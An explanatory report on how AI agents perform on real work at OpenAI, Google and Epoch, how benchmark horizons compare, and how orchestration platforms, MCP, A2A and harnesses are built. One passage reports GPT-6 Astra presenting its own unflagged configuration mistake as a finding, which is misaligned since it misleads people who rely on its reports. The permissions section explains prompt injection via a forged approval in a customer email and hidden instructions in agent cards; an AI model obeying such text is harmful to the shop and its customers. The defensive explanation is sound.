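OpenAI has released unusually detailed figures on how agents perform on tasks its staff delegate to them. *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, covers the company's whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks therefore probably lean towards work with a clear result, such as code that runs, and away from judgment tasks such as choosing an experiment. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times people on many of its test tasks.

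In the September post, a task could count as a success even if a human had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The hours refer to human working time, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took.

A second instalment in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures:

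| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models are only one possible reason for the rise. Researchers also changed what they delegated, and OpenAI acknowledges that better choices of task could account for part of the improvement. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents.

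The tasks could also have become harder, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. The September post found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the agents' improvement from changes in the mix of tasks.

The figure for inference code is low even though software is the field where agents do best on benchmarks. This is probably because the code has to run fast, on many machines, as part of a large system the agent did not write. An agent monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly has to read measurements and notice when they look wrong.

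Researchers have still increased their use of agents very quickly. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges outside customers, which are probably higher than its own costs. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily use was close to zero in February, about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump after June came from staff gaining access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day. One researcher in ten was already using over $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

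In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Running time reflects how much work researchers start, and time an agent spends stuck in a loop counts the same as productive time.

Other evidence suggests that researchers get value from the agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the leading agents. Yet in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop" (low-quality output).

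OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

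### From a proposed fix to a shipped one

An agent can complete a task without producing anything that the company running it will use. OpenAI runs an internal system called the Performance Factory, in which Codex agents investigate changes that made ChatGPT slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) combines OpenAI's engineering post with figures covering just over three months that OpenAI's performance team gave to VentureBeat.

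| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
| Investigations that found the root cause | More than 600 |
| Investigations that led to a proposed fix | About 400 |
| Shipped fixes that agents' suggestions influenced or matched | About 50 |
| Shipped fixes that were exactly the code Codex wrote | About 15 |

Engineers shipped fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes as written. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since an engineer may have preferred a different remedy or not yet dealt with the problem. A correct diagnosis is useful even without a fix, because finding the cause of a slowdown can take longer than removing it. But the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. The system finds the cause about 35% of the time and produces a fix that ships unchanged about 1% of the time.

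*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), written for the model's launch in October, describes a similar experience at Google on a smaller scale. The model worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up Google's own software for building agents, which has about 205,000 lines of code. Engineers shipped two of its optimisations and rejected four in review. These two cut the time needed to prepare a long session by about 40% and the time to load the software by 21%. This was launch publicity about a single run, so it does not show how often such runs work. It does show an agent producing valuable changes to a large existing program, with people still deciding which changes to keep even though the project has nearly 17,000 automated tests.

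Human reviewers look for more than tests can measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites a March study of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected many of the agents' code changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI models can do its own staff's work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some work tasks to AI, and the models failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger test from October, using tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked each result against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply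 to a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The unmet requirements may be the harder ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

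In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It based its conclusions on an unflagged mistake, much as the office agents in Hu and colleagues' study did with the invented subscription charges.

In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to communicate its point, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required them to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment.

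Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability.

Epoch removed at least one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models do well, the test's scores will understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do. Epoch is also one small organisation whose staff do writing and analysis, and a company that mostly processes invoices might find more tasks ready to hand over to agents.

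### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Two better-known tests cover a wider range of occupations, but their most widely quoted results are from 2025. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched that October, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. In early results cited in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or unusable files for 35.7%.

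Models from the same period got very different results on OpenAI's GDPval, launched a month earlier. It covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

The tests differ mainly in the kind of work they involve. In a GDPval task, the agent gets instructions and reference files and has to produce a specific product, such as a report or spreadsheet. A Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, which might involve video, architectural drawings or a working game, and the result has to be good enough for the client to accept. The models tested are about a year old, so neither figure shows what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

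Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also criticize GDPval's choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of the economy if the aim is to follow the most advanced models, because many ordinary tasks do not justify the price of using those models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx in November but did badly at software engineering. GDPx's selection of fields makes sense for comparing leading models, but GDPval's broader selection is better for measuring how much of the economy's work AI can do.

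### How far do benchmarks overstate real horizons?

Naam's November essay uses the company data to challenge METR's chart, comparing horizons at 80% success. For the benchmark figure, Naam uses a reconstruction that predicts a model's METR horizon from its ECI score, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in the data Google published with Gemini 4 Argon's model card, the document that describes the model and its testing.

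Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam uses the predicted horizons for the companies' own models. The original ratios therefore seem to be roughly four times as high because they compare a company's agents with a model stronger than its own.

Naam argues that any benchmark scored by a program, not only METR's, favours clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier, even in computing. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

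**A 12-minute horizon and a 46% success rate.** It may seem odd that an agent can be 80% reliable only on 12-minute tasks and still complete nearly half of those that take two to four hours. The figures are compatible because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) depend on the human time t:

(1 − p) ÷ p = (t ÷ h)^b

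OpenAI's two October figures are enough to estimate the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

odds of failure at 2.8 hours = 54 ÷ 46 = 1.17

odds of failure at 5.7 hours = 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86

Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.58 (b ≈ 0.66). At an 80% success rate, the odds of failure are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Reducing the odds from 1.17 to 0.25 requires halving the task's length about 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes, which is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.

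| Human time for the task | Curve through OpenAI's figures | Constant risk of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 83% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 76% |
| 2.8 hours | 46% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours | 35% | 21% |

The agents completed 35% of the tasks in the longer group. If errors simply accumulated with time, they would have completed only about a fifth of those tasks and almost never failed a 12-minute one. The curve also puts success at about 81% on a 15-minute task and 40% on a four-hour job. If the four-hour job were 16 of the 15-minute tasks in a row, each with an independent risk of failure, the agent would finish it only about 3% of the time.

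Much of the risk must therefore come from factors that don't depend on a task's length. An agent may lack information that the researcher took for granted, or the request may be ambiguous. The kind of work also matters, as the contrast between monitoring and inference code shows. Giving agents shorter tasks therefore improves reliability only slowly, and users would gain more by learning which kinds of task agents can do.

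One objection to Naam is that some real requests have no solution. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that cannot work or a fix for a bug that does not exist. Even a small share of such requests can greatly affect an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it must succeed on all the rest.

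The next table shows the effect on an agent whose success rate follows METR's curve with b = 0.6, the slope that fits METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon becomes shorter by | 50% horizon becomes shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 15% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 18% | 46 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | No horizon remains | 2.3 times |

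If 17% or 18% of the tasks were impossible, those tasks could on their own produce Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, without any difference in how well agents do the possible ones. Nobody has published the actual share, so this does not refute Naam. But it makes a comparison at 80% fragile, and the 50% horizon is a better basis for judging the size of the gap.

The benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours reconstructed from ECI also looks high. According to press accounts, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about four hours, roughly a seventh of the reconstructed figure. The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's internal work would then be about 20-fold at 80% success (4 hours against 12 minutes) and 18-fold at 50% (40 hours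 against 2.2 hours).

Those figures are rough, but they agree with each other more closely than the reconstruction agrees with either. Part of the remaining gap may also come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's participants are new to each project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume that one of its own researchers is doing the work, the same task would count as longer on METR's scale.

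Naam's claim that growth is slow is harder to defend than the claim about the size of the gap. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose new ones every day. As agents improve, people may delegate harder work of the same estimated length, so the internal horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability. People also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would make the horizon grow faster. Four months of data with an unknown mix of tasks cannot show which effect was stronger.

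**Differences between companies.** Another reply is that Anthropic's agents may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Naam answers that Anthropic has not published comparable data and should. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude did most of a job after a general instruction, with people supervising. This figure doesn't give success rates by task length, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents are ahead. The similar results at OpenAI and Google make it unlikely that the gap is limited to one company.

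A considerable gap remains after these corrections. At 50% success, the gap is roughly 18-fold, and a fifth of tasks being impossible would explain only about a factor of two. Naam is right that nobody should treat METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can take over at work, but the ratios above 100 rely on an unusually high benchmark estimate and a success level at which small problems have huge effects.

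### Do agents save people time?

Whether an agent saves its user time depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as how often it succeeds. In the best-known experiment on this, a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, and most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

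METR's February 2026 update on its follow-up study concluded that newer models materially speed developers up instead of slowing them down. But METR also decided that the study's design no longer gave reliable measurements, because AI had become too useful for developers to give it up on randomly chosen tasks. Some declined to take part, and others left out tasks where they expected AI to help a lot.

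Suppose a developer's tasks all normally take equally long, and AI cuts the time by 50% on half of them and by 10% on the rest. The true saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up most, the study measures only 10%. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

Agents also made it harder to measure how much time a task takes. In the original trial, a developer worked on one task at a time, so the hours spent on it were a fair measure of the effort it took. A developer who now starts three agents and finishes three tasks in two hours might record two hours for each, and the study would count six hours of work. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

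The developers' mistaken belief in 2025 is a reason for caution about surveys such as OpenAI's, which ask people how much agents are worth to them. OpenAI's researchers may still be right, since their agents are much stronger than those of 2025 and they can see many finished tasks. METR has begun looking for measures that don't rely on random assignment or opinion, including automated analysis of coding agents' records.

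## What do orchestration platforms do?

An orchestration platform adds software around the agent loop to handle problems such as a crash halfway through a job, a lost message, a full context window or an unauthorised action. Much of this software uses methods older than language models. Two open standards now cover how agents connect to tools and to each other. Researchers disagree about how much the software around a model raises success rates, and the effect depends on the model and the job.

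### Control flow

Suppose a shop uses an agent to process refunds, and a customer reports that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The agent has to find the order, check the refund policy, pay the customer through a payment service, record the refund in the shop's database and send an email.

A fixed workflow would run these steps in order and call a model only where a step needs one, for example to read the complaint. In a graph, the developer defines the permitted steps and the routes between them. Refunds above £100 might go to a manager, and a case with a missing photo might go back to the customer. In a model-directed loop, like the billing agent's, the model chooses each step itself.

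Workflows and graphs prevent skipped steps because every route to the payment passes through the policy check. They handle unforeseen cases badly, such as a customer who would rather have a new lid and half the money. A model-directed loop can deal with that customer, but it may skip the policy check or never stop. Platforms therefore limit how long a loop can run. In the experiments in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the harness stopped agents after 250 or 300 steps. Developers can also combine the designs by running a loop inside one step of a graph.

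### Checkpoints, retries and the double refund

The agent's process might crash after the payment service sends the £40 but before the agent records it. If the platform then restarts the job from the beginning, the agent finds no refund in the database and pays again, even though the model reasoned correctly from the information it had.

If the platform saves a checkpoint (a record of the agent's progress) right after the payment, the new process resumes at the recording step. But if the crash happens after the payment and before the platform saves the checkpoint, the new process resumes from a checkpoint made before the payment, and the agent pays twice.

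Closing this gap requires the payment to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The agent's software attaches a unique key to the request, and the payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original receipt without moving the money again.

| What the platform does after the crash | What happens | Customer receives |
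|---|---|---|
| Restarts from the beginning | The database shows no refund, so the agent pays again | £80 |
| Resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment | The agent repeats the payment | £80 |
| Resumes from that checkpoint and reuses the key saved in it | The service returns the first receipt, and the agent records the refund | £40 |

The platform must save the key before it pays, because a restarted agent that generated a new key would be making a new request. It should also save the amount and repeat the saved request exactly, since running the model again might produce a different amount, such as £35.

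The same key makes retries safe. When the payment service doesn't respond, the harness can't determine whether the request or the reply got lost. With the key, it can send the request again, usually after a longer wait each time. However, retries only help with temporary faults. If the customer's account has closed, every attempt will fail, and the model or a person has to find another way to pay.

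Some actions cannot be made idempotent. If a crash occurs while the agent is sending an email, the platform may have to risk either sending it twice or not sending it at all. A duplicate bank transfer would do much more harm than a duplicate email.

### Context and memory

A checkpoint can preserve a long run, but the model still has to fit what it needs into its context window. NanoHarness, a small test harness built by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, for example, compacts the conversation in stages. It writes large tool results to files and leaves only each file's location and a short preview in the conversation. If the history is still too long, it shortens older material while keeping the 20 most recent messages. As a last resort, a model writes a summary.

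The files serve as external memory that the agent can search or reread later. They keep details that a summary might omit, but the agent has to know to look for them. NanoHarness handles instructions similarly. The prompt contains a short catalogue of "skills", such as how to diagnose a failed build, and the agent loads a skill's full instructions only when it needs them.

### Permissions and human approval

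A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the shop's policy from a sentence in a customer's email, so it may follow text from outside as if it were an instruction. A customer could write that a manager has already approved a refund of £4,000, and the agent might issue the refund. Web pages, documents and tool results carry the same risk, which security researchers call prompt injection.

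Platforms therefore enforce permissions in ordinary code that no text in the conversation can change. The refund tool might accept only the logged-in customer's orders, cap the refund at the price paid, and require a manager's approval above £100. With these limits, an agent that believed the false claim still could not refund £4,000 for a kettle.

Human approval also depends on saved state. The platform saves a checkpoint, shows the manager the exact payment and waits, overnight if necessary. After approval, it should make the payment exactly as shown, because if the model wrote a new request, it might change the amount.

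### Tracing and evaluation

A trace is a timed record of the model's requests, the tool calls and their results. The shop can use it to find two payment calls with different keys and attribute the fault to the restart. Otherwise, it would know only that a customer received £80.

Evaluation means running the agent on a set of test cases, ideally after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows why changes to the harness need testing too. It tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banks' conduct rules. One model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but 82.1% in one that made it search for the policy. Another model did about equally well in all five. A shop that moved its refund policy from the prompt into a searchable library could therefore see a similar drop or no drop at all.

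### Model Context Protocol: from agent to tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Each harness and each tool needs to support it only once, whereas connecting ten harnesses to ten tools without a shared standard could take 100 separate connectors.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. In the refund example, the harness asks the shop's payment server for its list of tools and puts their descriptions in the model's context. When the model asks to pay the refund, the harness checks its permissions and sends the server a message like this:

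| Part of the message | Refund example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | 2026-07-28 | Identifies the rules the message follows |
| Method | tools/call | Asks the server to run a tool |
| Tool name | issue_refund | Lets a security gateway allow or block the call without opening the rest |
| Arguments | Order 1182, £40, refund key | Gives the tool what it needs |
| Client details | Name, version and abilities of the shop's software | Identifies the sender |

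The server pays the refund and returns the result, which the harness adds to the context. The key is an ordinary argument here, so it prevents a double payment only if the tool's developer built in support for it.

The server can also request confirmation before making a payment. It replies that it needs input, and the harness shows the question to a person, then resends the original request with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now lets servers send such questions only while they are handling a request, so users never get a prompt unconnected to a request in progress.

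According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), earlier versions of the protocol required the client and server to open a session first. In the July 2026 version, each message contains everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. A tool that has to link several calls can return a reference, such as a case number, for the model to pass back. The MCP project found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the model has access to the reference and can use it with other tools.

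Anthropic has not run MCP alone since December 2025, when the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that software kits for MCP had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The current version dates from July. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Developers now get at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed.

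The largest known gap concerns identity. MCP's authorization process relies on a person approving access in a browser, but many agents run on servers while their user is away, or pass part of their authority to a subagent. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed a standard way to recognise such agents among its priorities. Support for long-running work is still an optional extension. A feature that lets servers notify agents of new events, so that agents don't have to keep checking, reached beta only in November.

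### Agent2Agent: from agent to agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for delegating work to an agent that another team or company runs. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating agent sees a description of the other agent and the progress of the task, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

Suppose the shop's agent has to find out whether the kettle broke in transit. It fetches the courier agent's "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills, where to send messages and how to log in. It then sends that agent a message about the parcel. The courier's agent creates a task with its own ID and marks it "submitted" and then "working". If it needs a photo of the box, it changes the status to "input required" and waits. Finally, it attaches a damage report (an "artifact" in A2A) and marks the task "completed".

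By default, the shop's first call stays open until the task finishes or pauses, which suits an answer that takes seconds. For a longer job, such as an inquiry that takes an hour, the shop's agent can ask for an immediate reply and check back later, keep a connection open for updates, or give the courier's agent a web address where it can send updates.

A2A allows duplicate deliveries, so an update sent to a web address may arrive twice. If a damage report triggers a refund, the shop needs the same protection against duplicates as it does after a crash. The courier can also lose work. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare warns that A2A's software kit keeps tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the developer switches to a database.

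Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed version 1.0 for a November release. Version 1.0 isn't directly compatible with the previous version, so an agent that works with older software has to support both.

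A2A has no standard directory of agents. It also has no precise way to describe a skill beyond names, tags and examples, so a model or a developer has to judge which agent suits a task. Tracing a request is also difficult because it can pass through several agents and MCP servers that keep separate records.

An agent card is untrusted text, because an attacker could copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in a skill's description. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that cards can carry a digital signature, which lets the receiving agent confirm the web domain a card came from. The shop still has to decide whether to trust the company behind that domain.

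### What a hosted platform leaves to the customer

Companies can run agents on their own machines or pay a cloud provider to host them. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, describes hosted agents in Foundry, the company's platform for AI applications. Customers can build these agents with Microsoft's framework, another framework such as LangGraph, or their own code.

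| Microsoft supplies | The customer remains responsible for |
|---|---|
| A separate identity and web address for each agent | Deciding what each user may do in the application |
| An isolated workspace for each session, which shuts down when idle and resumes with its files | The agent's effects on the business |
| Fixed versions of each agent | How the application handles data |
| Access to tools, private networking and, for agents built on its hosting libraries, automatic traces | Evidence that the whole system behaves correctly |

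Microsoft would supply the refund agent's identity and workspace and could record the payment call. The shop would have to make sure the customer got the £40 only once. Resuming with the same files doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may have last saved them before the payment.

The features that would help most with a crash, including a store for the agent's state and "resilient long-running execution", were still in preview in October. Limits on where an agent can send data and controls on individual tool calls were also in preview. Microsoft offers no service guarantee for preview features and advises against using them in production. Customers can build their own checkpoints in a database, but they have to write and test the recovery code.

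### How much does the harness contribute?

Researchers measure the effect of a harness by changing it while keeping the model fixed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains, which came from separating three jobs that an agent usually does in a single conversation. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires and chooses the next subtask. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor then checks the result but cannot change it. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

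All three roles used the same model, and the tests with Qwen and Claude models ran them through Claude Code.

| Test | Model | Comparison harness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench: 114 tasks using both screen and command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0: 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
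| OSWorld 2.0: 34 of the desktop tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The WeaveBench result is strong evidence that the design helps, because both runs used the same model, underlying harness and computer access. In one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent detected that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failure, and later executors collected the missing evidence instead. The OSWorld comparison is weaker evidence because LongHorizon-Harness could use the command line as well as the screen, while the comparison runs took one screen action at a time. The extra access may explain part of the gain.

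The improvement can require many more tokens. Qwen used 2.3 times as many on WeaveBench, although it used 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The gains were smaller on some short analytical tasks, and performance fell in a few categories. Auditing can catch wrong answers, but it can't give the model abilities it lacks.

**Comparing harnesses with reruns.** Most comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, so a harness can look better by luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, addressed this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They also cut off web access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts.

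The table gives the number of the 45 hardest bugs that three of the models fixed in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |

No harness was best for every model. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. On a larger set of easier bugs, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was only 0.2 percentage points, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

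Some pairings did show real differences. On the larger set, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, which did not continue answers that had reached the output limit. Costs varied more than success rates. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points.

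The good result for Ma and colleagues' auditor is compatible with the near-tie between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent because the two studies tested different things. Liu and Han compared finished products on bug repair, where the software gives the agent feedback. Ma and colleagues added independent checking to longer tasks with many requirements to track.

A harness can also work better with one model than another. In WeaveBench's own results, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. These differences could arise if each company trains its models with its own harness, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

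Very large score gaps may come from a harness that fits the test badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a small set of software bugs on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised coding harness and 34% in a general one. Liu and Han describe another case, in which a harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. Outside coding, *Mingbird* (2026) reports that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found gaps of up to 28 points within a single model on research questions.

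Across many benchmarks, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses researchers include, and adding an old, weak model would raise it. For a user choosing between two leading models of similar ability, the harness could still matter more.

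### Do better models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary?

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) suggests that models trained inside an agent loop can do much of what once required a specialised harness, such as recovering from a failed step. According to the paper, a stronger model in a basic coding harness tends to catch up with a weaker model in a specialised one.

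The benefit of a more elaborate harness depends on the model and can be negligible. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that one added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on bug repair but only 5.5 points to a stronger model's. Liu and Han cite a study that kept the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did best on research tasks in a minimal harness, while a weaker model scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every harness tested.

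A harness has more errors to correct in a weak model than in a strong one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The harnesses raised its average score from about 0.49 to 0.76 out of 1. The gains were smaller when the model using the harness was stronger, and a harness could turn that model's correct answers into wrong ones.

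The pattern does not hold for open-ended programming tasks, such as writing a whole program. On these, Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that only the more capable models could make good use of a complex harness. When they tested the harness's parts separately, structured tools and subagents designed for the task helped most consistently, while context compression and general-purpose subagents sometimes made results worse. They ran every model with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to leading reasoning models.

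Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that a harness can help strong models as well as weak ones. On 17 game-related tasks, their design raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 and cut its token use by a third. The weaker Qwen's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its token use tripled, probably because it needed more rounds of correction.

Some of these gains may have a computational explanation. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to perform each step of a harness's procedure may still be unable to carry out the whole procedure alone. A harness can call the model many times, track failed attempts and return to an earlier one. To do the same by itself, the model might have to be larger or write much more reasoning. Better models could therefore learn to carry out such a procedure alone, but using a harness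 might still take less computation.

The parts of a harness that tell the model how to work, such as planning prompts and reminders, are the most likely to become unnecessary. Checkpoints, payment keys and spending limits deal with problems that better reasoning doesn't remove. Even a flawless model would pay the £40 twice if its process crashed after paying and the replacement had no record of the payment. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes that once a harness has a basic set of tools, further work on it improves safety and day-to-day operation more than completion rates. Benchmarks that count only completed tasks would miss most of that benefit.

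## When do several agents work better than one?

Several agents tend to beat one when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other, or when a program can pick out the best of many attempts. They tend to do worse when each step depends on the one before, because information gets lost when one agent hands work to another. Teams also usually use more computing, so a better score may come from the extra computing rather than the teamwork.

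### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose the shop in the refund example wants a new courier for fragile goods. A coordinator could give each of four subagents one courier to research, then combine their reports. In a pipeline, one agent would collect prices, the next would estimate breakages, and the last would write a recommendation. In a discussion, several agents would each form a view and then debate their views. Independent attempts with selection would suit the billing bug better. Five agents would each write a repair, and test results would determine which one to keep.

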